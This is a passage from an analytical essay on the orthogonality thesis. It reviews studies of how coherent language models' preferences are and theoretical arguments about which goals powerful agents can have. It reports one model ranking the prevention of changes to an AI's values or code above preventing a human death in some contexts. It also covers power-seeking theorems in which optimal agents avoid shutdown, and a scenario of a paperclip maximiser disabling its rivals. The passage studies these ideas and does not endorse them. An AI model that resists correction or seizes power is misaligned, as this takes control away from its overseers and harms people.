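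*Alignment Revisited* (2025) includes a test of this kind. It describes a treatment programme either as saving 100 people or as one in which 200 people die, which are the same outcome if 300 people are infected. We could defend a model that prefers the first description as Maurice defended himself, by counting the two as different outcomes, but the model's preferences would then be partly about wording.

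This symmetry is much less demanding than anonymity. An agent that cares only about Ann has a goal that violates anonymity, but it can be very good at achieving that goal. An agent that changes its mind whenever someone rewords the question will find it hard to pursue any goal.

We can't test for a symmetry after averaging over it. Suppose a model always answers "A". If we ask about each pair of outcomes in both orders and average the answers, every outcome wins half the time, so the model looks indifferent. Averaging over all the transformations in a finite group always gives an invariant result. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removed any effect of order before they measured coherence.

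They did test other changes. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typos, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and put long software logs before the questions. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions.

### Order, irrelevant options and context

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. After correcting for the order of the options, they gave each model a transitivity score, with 1 meaning that its choices were always consistent. The scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1 for several models. Every model also preferred portfolios with higher returns and lower risk.

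But when the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position. On a scale from 0 (always the same position) to 1 (no favourite), nine of the twelve scored below 0.1. This bias is harmless when the options are identical, but it can determine which one a model chooses when they are close in value.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed every model's odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, though it should have made no difference. In the table, a stability score of 1 means the odds didn't change, and 8B means a model has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

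| Smaller and larger model | Transitivity | Stability of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 8B and 14B | 0.957 and 0.983 | 0.644 and 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0.994 and 1.000 | 0.920 and 0.763 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.586 and 0.301 |

In each pair, the larger model is at least as transitive as the smaller one, but a bad third option affects it more. This is partly because the score is lower for a more decisive model, given the same change in how much it values the options. The larger Qwen model reacts about twice as strongly as the smaller one to an extra percentage point of return. After correcting for this, the third option affects both Qwen models about equally, roughly as much as two and a half percentage points of return. The same correction doesn't explain why the third option affects GPT-4o more than GPT-4o mini, because GPT-4o reacts less strongly to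 return.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. Khan and colleagues also report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues don't replicate when a model can answer that it is indifferent.

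That matters because a forced choice hides both indifference and preferential gaps, and something trivial may then decide the answer. Mazeika and colleagues call a model's preferences more complete when it chooses more decisively, while Buchanan and Foster call them more complete when it sticks to the permitted letters. Neither is completeness as the axiom defines it. To find a gap like the one between the egg and the album, we would have to check whether adding a dollar to one side decides the choice.

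The task a model is working on also affects its preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the utility experiment on a smaller scale, with 50 outcomes and five models. They asked each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and let the models reason before choosing. The overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

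For six of seven world regions, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values or code above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. Of the five models, it was the most sensitive to context, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least sensitive.

A model may have more reason to change its choice when the context changes than when the order of the options does. If it is writing a script for someone else, for example, it might reasonably choose what that person would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. Even so, we can't assume that a model will act on the same exchange rate in a different context.

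### One noisy ranking or several?

A model that gives different answers to the same question might still have a single ranking and make random mistakes. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with short stories about violations of seven moral principles, including fairness and loyalty. They asked five models which of two violations was worse. Each model judged six sets of stories, each presented in two orders, for a total of 60 tests.

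In 36 of the 60 tests, the model's more likely answers for every pair fit a single ranking. Seven violations form 21 pairs, and random answers to 21 pairs would fit a ranking only about once in 416 times. But the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 tests.

Swapping the order of the two violations also changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of these, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets. The researchers read each model's preference from the probabilities of its first token, before it could reason, so the models might do better with time to think.

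Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. The model's choices could then be circular overall, like the majority votes of Alice, Bob and Carol's board.

Seven models compared 50 items in every possible pair. Some comparisons were about jokes or whom a runaway car should hit, and others were about the populations of cities or the half-lives of atoms. Suppose a model has one ranking and makes the same kind of random error about every item. If it chooses X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time, it should choose X over Z at least 80% of the time. The models violated this condition more than random error could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. One of them, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male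 athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. In the car dilemmas, the best fit was effectively one ranking for Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But the best fit was also nearly five for OLMo 3 7B when it compared the populations of cities, which have only one correct ranking. The rankings in a mixture may therefore be different ways of guessing rather than rival sets of values.

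### Errors on long tasks

A powerful agent also has to act on its goal over many steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks again and again, usually at least 30 times, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias comes from errors that a model makes consistently, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance comes from differences between its attempts. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance. By this measure, a model that failed in a different way each time would be more incoherent than one that steadily pursued the wrong goal.

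In tests on science questions, programming and AI safety, incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks need more reasoning, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the rise. Among attempts at the same task, the longer half was more incoherent than the shorter half, although both halves were about equally successful.

The effect of model size depended on the task. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors overall. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as total error falls. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, its incoherence is 25%. A larger model whose squared bias and variance are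 both 5 has an incoherence of 50%, but only a quarter of the total error.

The researchers also trained models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models became larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that their ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to move towards it consistently.

This kind of incoherence is different from violating the axioms. An agent that always pays to trade around the same cycle of options violates them with no variance, while an agent with a perfectly coherent goal can have high variance if its actions often go wrong. Still, the results make it less safe to assume that a model with transitive preferences in short tests will pursue them steadily through a long task. Averaging several answers reduces the variance in proportion to their number, but an agent acting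 in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

Larger models seem to have fewer circular preferences, which supports the defenders of the orthogonality thesis who leave such preferences out of goal space. There is much less evidence that larger models become less sensitive to how we present a choice, and forced choices can't show that their preferences become complete.

### Do models come to want the same things?

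Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utilities that different models assigned to the same outcomes. The utilities of more capable models were more similar to each other.

But averaging can exaggerate agreement. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets of stories and both orders, four of the five models had almost the same moral ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings the model had produced in the individual tests. Chawla and colleagues also found that models can agree on average while the separate rankings behind their choices differ, and can disagree on average while those rankings match.

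Models still disagree about a good deal. Among the twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested, the most risk-averse was nearly four times as risk-averse as the least. Models agree most clearly on broad comparisons that most people would also agree with, such as preferring saving a life to receiving money and receiving money to being in debt.

### Rational constraint or shared training data?

Even if models' values are converging, greater coherence can't be the reason, because the relabelling proof shows that the axioms don't favour any particular values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text.

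If Geraschenko was right that understanding symmetry removes goals, we might expect more capable models to converge on preferences that respect more symmetries. GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives don't fit this, and neither do the team's results on time. The team asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum 1 to 60 months later, and worked out which later sum each model valued as much as the $1,000. Among the models whose answers gave a consistent curve, hyperbolic discounting fitted better and exponential discounting fitted worse as capability increased, so the more capable models were further from stationarity.

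People tend to discount hyperbolically as well, so the models may have picked this up from human writing. They might also have allowed for the risk that a later payment would never arrive. (Since one option was always immediate, the experiment doesn't show whether a model would change its mind as the later date approached.)

Developers can also change a model's preferences by training it further. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched those levels. Mazeika and colleagues used a similar method to move a model's political preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly. If a capable system could have only the models' original preferences, this retraining should have made the models less capable.

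A more direct test would be to train equally capable models from scratch on texts that express very different values. If the models still came to agree, shared data couldn't explain the agreement.

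## How would a smaller goal space change the claim that arbitrary goals are possible?

Suppose some of the proposed constraints are real, so that powerful agents can't have every goal we can describe. How much this matters depends on what we want the orthogonality thesis to tell us. People use the name for at least three claims:

- Existence: for almost any goal, some powerful agent with that goal could exist. This is the weak form of the thesis.
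- No extra difficulty: such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal. This is the strong form.
- Equal likelihood: among the powerful agents that people will actually build, most goals are about equally likely.

Bostrom argues that agents with arbitrary goals can exist, and Yudkowsky argues that they can exist and that building them involves no extra difficulty. Neither thesis includes the claim that all goals are equally likely, but some arguments that a superintelligence would almost certainly be hostile rely on something like it.

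| What is true of a given goal | Existence | No extra difficulty | Equal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No powerful agent can have it | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A powerful agent can have it, but only by being less efficient | Holds | Fails | Probably fails |
| A powerful agent can easily have it, but training rarely produces it | Holds | Holds | Fails |

If every powerful agent had to respect anonymity, favouring Ann would belong in the top row. If intelligent agents only tend to give up such goals, as Taylor suspects, favouring Ann could belong in the bottom row, and both forms of the thesis could still be true of that goal. The goal of being stupid belongs in the top row for any agent that has to stay intelligent. A goal that an agent must keep translating into new theories of physics belongs in the middle row if translating it takes more work than it would for an agent paid to pursue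 the same goal. Countable Independence would put unbounded utility functions in the top row, but each has a bounded version that ranks outcomes in the same order.

Excluding a few goals doesn't refute the claim that an agent can have "almost any" goal, and it isn't obvious how to count the exclusions. In the example of Ann, Bob, Cara and Dan, anonymity leaves only one ranking in ten trillion, yet an agent can still prefer any number of happy people from none to four.

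### Taylor's argument from limited computing power

Taylor's case against the strong form starts with an ideal agent, which would give every possibility a probability, update them all by Bayes' rule whenever it learned something, and maximise expected utility. Doing this exactly in a complex environment would take an impossible amount of computation. Taylor therefore expects unintelligent agents to have beliefs and values far from the ideal. She expects very intelligent agents to come close to it, because agents that don't are vulnerable to money pumps. If so, values vary with intelligence, which contradicts the strong form. She also doubts the weak form, because incoherent values would limit how intelligent an agent could become.

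Defenders of the thesis can point out that the ideal doesn't specify a utility function. Taylor replies that this shows only that intelligence doesn't lead to a single goal. Anyone who uses the ideal as a model of all agents has assumed extremely high intelligence.

Her argument is only as strong as the money pump arguments, which are much stronger against circular preferences than against incomplete ones. Even if it works, it restricts only how an agent's preferences fit together. A muddled agent could become a coherent paperclip maximiser if it roughly wanted paperclips, or a coherent benefactor if it roughly wanted people to be happy. By the relabelling proof, coherence doesn't favour either outcome.

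Taylor also interprets the strong form as the claim that an agent's code should be about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal. She expects some agents to have shorter code than this, because their goals reuse concepts they need anyway. Suppose the intelligence takes a million bits, and a goal takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 200 using the agent's existing concepts. The whole agent then takes 1,000,200 bits instead of 1,001,000.

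This means some goals take fewer bits to specify than expected, but no goal takes more. If an intelligent design has a slot for any goal, a goal that can't re-use anything still adds only its own 1,000 bits. The saving is a better objection to the claim that all goals are equally likely than to the claim that they are possible, since a simpler agent may be easier to find. Taylor, however, doubts that intelligent agents have a separate slot for goals.

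### Trading beliefs for values

One of her reasons is that we can change an agent's beliefs and values together without changing what it does. Suppose an agent isn't sure which of two worlds it lives in and must choose between actions a and b. A second agent thinks world 1 is twice as likely as world 2, but cares only half as much about what happens in world 1.

| | Probability of world 1 and world 2 | Utility of a in each world | Utility of b in each world | Expected utility of a and b |
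|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1/2 and 1/2 | 6 and 0 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 2.5 |
| Second agent | 2/3 and 1/3 | 3 and 0 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 1.67 |

Both agents choose a. In general, we can pick any positive number k(w) for each world w, multiply the world's probability by k(w), and divide all utilities in that world by k(w). The probabilities must still add up to 1, so we also divide them by their new total, Z:

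P′(w) = k(w)P(w)/Z and U′(a, w) = U(a, w)/k(w).

When we multiply the two, k(w) cancels:

Σ P′(w)U′(a, w) = (1/Z) Σ P(w)U(a, w).

Every action's expected utility changes by the same factor, so the agent's choices stay the same. In the example, k is 2 for world 1 and 1 for world 2, so Z is 3/2 and every expected utility is multiplied by 2/3.

Taylor argues that intelligence surely affects an agent's beliefs, and that it probably affects the agent's values too if we can redescribe beliefs as values. She considers this weaker than her argument from computing power, because someone could reply that only some beliefs change with further thought, and that values resemble the ones that don't.

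The trade cannot change how the agent ranks outcomes within a world, because we divide every utility in that world by the same positive number. So we can redescribe an agent that wants paperclips as one that cares less about paperclips in world 1, but not as one that wants staples.

To get around this limit, Taylor suggests giving all agents the same utility function, "maximise U", and treating every difference between them as a difference in their beliefs about what U is. She points out that Yudkowsky's thought experiment about aliens who pay for paperclips already does something similar, since we imagine having a strange belief instead of a strange desire. A more intelligent person would form different beliefs about which aliens are honest and what they will reward, and so would pursue different things. But if nothing an agent could observe would change its belief that U is the number of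 paperclips, it will act exactly like an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake.

### Beliefs that never settle

Taylor's other main reason comes from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It works like a betting market in which a growing number of computer programs bet on statements, a theorem prover settles the bets it can, and the prices serve as probabilities. The method is far too slow for practical use, but over time its probabilities become consistent with one another.

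Some statements are undecidable, meaning that the theorem prover will never prove or disprove them. Their probabilities can settle almost anywhere, so reasoners can still disagree about them after unlimited thinking. In this respect, these probabilities resemble values. But we usually can't tell in advance which statements are undecidable, and their probabilities still change as the method makes them consistent with one another. Taylor concludes that the method doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that converge and values that never change.

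She suggests adding symbols for utility to the statements the method considers. To see what might happen, suppose an agent gives a 90% probability to each of "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". At most two of these can be true, so the probabilities can't add up to more than 200%, but they add up to 270%. The agent will have to lower at least one of them, so its values will change as it thinks.

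An agent designed like this would violate strong orthogonality. But its designers could instead write down a fixed rule for counting paperclips and use logical induction only to predict how many paperclips each action would produce. The example shows that thinking can change some agents' values, but not that it has to change every agent's.

### Diagonal and oblique

Taylor contrasts orthogonality with what she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She bases the name on the philosopher Nick Land's description of a "diagonal" between intelligence and goals. She rejects both diagonality and strong orthogonality. Her own obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same, and that agents don't divide neatly into a part that changes and a part that doesn't.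 She guesses that the relationship is about three degrees away from diagonal, but says she isn't sure what question she is answering with this number.

Wei Dai replied that her view makes little practical difference. If mature superintelligences can end up with different values, and only some of those values are ours or ones we should have, then which kind people build matters as much as ever. He thought this put her much closer to Yudkowsky than to Land, whose view implies that we should simply make machines more intelligent. Dai also wondered whether she meant something more worrying, that our real values are the ones we have now and perhaps no superintelligence could share them.

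### How much inefficiency would matter?

Christiano had a similar worry. In the comments on Arbital, he objected that the 99% confidence Yudkowsky and others had expressed in the thesis was much too high, even if a paperclip maximiser only had to be half as efficient as its rivals. He thought the only robust argument was that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, and that nothing about efficiency follows from this.

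We can extend his calculation to a race between two projects, where luck typically doubles or halves each project's productivity. On a logarithmic scale, a 5% handicap is about 0.05 and the typical difference in luck between them is about 0.98, so luck nearly always matters more. But Christiano noted that the handicap would matter more if luck averaged out over time. The last column below assumes that each project's luck is the average of 100 independent draws on that scale.

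| Handicap | Chance of winning with one draw of luck | Chance of winning when 100 draws average out |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 30% |
| 10% | 46% | 14% |
| 50% | 24% | Practically none |

Christiano also expected a handicap to matter more with more than two competitors. Overall, he estimated the loss from a 5% gap at perhaps tenths of a percent and thought that a little international coordination could avoid it. He was more concerned that people would underestimate the gap, for example by arguing that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective.

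Christiano thought most of the plausible ways for orthogonality to fail would be bad news, because he expected human values to be ruled out as a goal before paperclips were. According to Arbital, one reason he gave was that developers might be able to supervise an AI's training well enough only if its goal is a direct function of its sensory data. In that case, an AI could want a high reward signal but not human flourishing.

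In that case, a smaller goal space would undermine only one of the two conclusions Yudkowsky draws from the thesis. Building a powerful benevolent AI would be impossible, but it would still be true that an AI with some other goal wouldn't become benevolent on its own.

### Would competition remove pointless goals?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, develops an argument closer to Land's. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. But it claims agents that value intelligence for its own sake will beat agents with pointless goals in the long run.

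A paperclip maximiser has to keep its idea of a paperclip intact through every change in its understanding of physics. It also has to refuse modifications that would make its motives better adapted to its surroundings, while fighting off competitors that don't have to do either. According to the essay, even small disadvantages are therefore likely to matter in a ruthless competition. It cites humans as weak evidence that goals don't stay fixed, since a drive to explore the next valley eventually led them to map radiation from the early universe.

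Arbital answers this sort of argument by saying that a paperclip maximiser can value intelligence as a means. If we think it would fall behind because it isn't curious, we are claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than it does. A sufficiently intelligent agent would also know this better way, and would do as much research as a curious agent for as long as research helped it make more paperclips.

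The essay replies that being able to do research isn't enough, because an agent's motives also have to survive reflection and unexpected changes. But it doesn't show that this is harder for an agent that wants paperclips than for one that wants intelligence. Intelligence also needs a definition that still works after new discoveries.

Competition would more plausibly eliminate agents that can't postpone spending on their final goals. Suppose two agents start with equal resources and can double them every year, but one spends 10% of its resources on its final goal before each doubling. After ten years, it will have only 0.9^10 ≈ 35% as much as the other. A paperclip maximiser can avoid this by making no paperclips until it has won. A benevolent agent that has to keep people fed and safe in the meantime can't postpone all its spending, so this kind of competition could favour the paperclip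 maximiser.

A powerful agent might also escape competition. If a paperclip maximiser gained a large enough lead to disable every rival, it could keep its goal, however inefficient. The essay calls this the real crux, but argues that the winner would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and guard against threats it couldn't foresee. Those tasks give it a reason to stay intelligent, but no reason to stop wanting paperclips.

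One commenter doubts that competition always favours intelligence. Ants are enormously successful because they suit their surroundings, and software that copies itself very easily might do even better by being simple, numerous and quick to change. The author replies that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

The essay names some results that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models keeping their exact training goals through major changes in their understanding of the world, or agents with narrow goals routinely beating agents that pursue intelligence.

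### Does intelligence need values of a particular kind?

Francis Heylighen objects to orthogonality in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* because he thinks an intelligent agent needs values to decide what deserves its attention. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, so there are about 30^60 (4 × 10^88) possible games. No computer could examine them all, and the real world has far more possibilities than chess. Animals cope because their senses pick out dangers and opportunities and ignore most other things. Heylighen argues that an agent with one rigid utility function and no such filters would never finish working out what to do.

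But a filter doesn't have to reflect an agent's final goal. Chess programs play extremely well by estimating which positions are promising and ignoring most of the others. A paperclip maximiser could similarly learn that iron ore and factories usually deserve its attention. Its judgments about what is promising would be instrumental values, which can serve any final goal that gives the agent something to learn from.

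Heylighen's argument about language models is better understood as an objection to the claim that all goals are equally likely. These models learn which continuations of a text are plausible, and the people who wrote their training texts had human values. If we ask a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, he thinks there is no chance that it will suggest using human flesh as raw material. The chance can't be zero, since human writing includes horror stories, and Heylighen himself says that developers have to train models to refuse requests such as how to make a bomb. Still, he has a good reason to expect models trained on human writing to have some goals much more often than others.

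### Drawing a goal at random

If we knew nothing about how an agent came to have its goal, we might treat goals symmetrically. The relabelling proof shows that if one goal is coherent, so is every goal we get by swapping outcomes. We could go further and assume these goals are equally likely, though coherence alone doesn't justify this.

Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to outcome A, or right, where it can choose between B and C. If we draw the three utilities independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome has a 1/3 chance of being the best. Going right is therefore best with probability 2/3. If going right led to a choice of n outcomes, the probability would be n/(n + 1). The utilities don't have to be independent, provided that swapping outcomes doesn't change the probabilities and ties have probability zero.

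Alexander Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They take any reward function, which assigns a reward to each state of the agent's environment, and consider every way of redistributing its rewards among the states. In one small example, an agent can enter an end state with no further choices, which we can think of as shutdown, or move towards three other states where it could stay forever. For any reward function, at least half of the redistributed versions make it best to avoid shutdown.

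*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three quarters. If the four rewards all differ, an agent that wants the highest average reward will settle in the state with the highest reward, and shutdown is that state in exactly a quarter of the versions. The paper suggests that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

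But symmetry alone often doesn't determine which of two positions an agent will probably prefer. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves this with an example, applied here to four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

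| Agent's utilities | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of promoting one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the other three | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers to promote the one good outcome. Shuffling the outcomes within each row doesn't change these results, so we can't learn which kind of agent to expect by treating outcomes symmetrically.

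### How a symmetry changes the odds

So far, we have required symmetry only of our probabilities. An agent that favours Ann is as likely as one that favours Bob, and both are possible. An invariance requirement such as anonymity would exclude both, which would change the odds in the left-or-right example.

Suppose every agent has to satisfy anonymity, and we draw one random utility for each possible number of happy people:

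| A (left) | B or C (right) | Right is better | Left is better | They tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is happy | Only Ann is happy, or only Bob is | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only Ann is happy | Only Bob is happy, or everyone is | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only Ann is happy | Only Bob is happy, or only Cara is | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without anonymity, the right-hand choice is better with probability 2/3 in every row. Anonymity requires B and C to have equal value in the top row, so the extra option on the right adds nothing and the agent is effectively choosing between two outcomes. A smaller goal space can therefore weaken the argument that agents will probably prefer more options, because some of those options may make no difference to any agent in that space.

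A smaller goal space can't weaken a result that holds for every goal except complete indifference. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also gives a result of this kind, for an agent that can gain power in every direction, meaning that it could shift any probabilities it can already bring about a little further towards any outcome. Every agent that maximises expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others would prefer to have this extra power.

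That result is about power an agent can gain without giving up anything it values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that something can help an agent achieve many of its goals and still not be worth what the agent would have to sacrifice for it. More money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A paperclip maximiser has no such competing concerns. If every goal in a smaller goal space included some concern for other people, power that required sacrifices might appeal to fewer agents, but none of the constraints on preferences requires that concern unless it is already assumed.

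### Which description should we count over?

If we pick a favourite at random from the 16 outcomes for the four people, there is a 1/16 chance that it will be "everyone is happy". If anonymity leaves only five orbits and we pick one at random, the chance rises to 1/5. The chance of picking "nobody is happy" rises by the same amount.

Even without a constraint, we could have described the example by listing either 16 outcomes or the five possible numbers of happy people. *counting arguments in ai safety*, an online essay, compares this sort of problem to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a random straight line between two points on a circle and the probability that it is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The word "random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how we draw the line. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints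 at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a random radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

The essay argues that the same is true of a random goal. Even if friendly goals occupy a tiny part of goal space, we can't infer that a superintelligence will probably be unfriendly unless we know how its goal came about.

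One commenter replies that friendly goals will be rare under almost any reasonable description, because making them common takes a lot of specific information. This is plausible if we give longer descriptions a lower probability. If each extra bit halves the probability, a goal that takes 30 bits to describe is about a million times less likely than one that takes 10. Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal such as making paperclips. But a probability based on length no longer treats relabelled goals as equally likely, and it depends on the language we write the descriptions in. In a language with a short word for human welfare, a friendly goal could be among the simplest.

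The essay's author answers with an example from biology. Among all possible DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would produce legs, and most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet nearly all land animals that evolved this much intelligence have legs or had ancestors with legs. Training might similarly make a rare kind of goal common, though nobody knows how hard it is to design training that does this for friendly goals. The commenter agrees that training matters far more than the initial count, and roughly estimates that the chance of a neural network being friendly rises from astronomically small for a random network to about 50% after training on human text and further training by developers.
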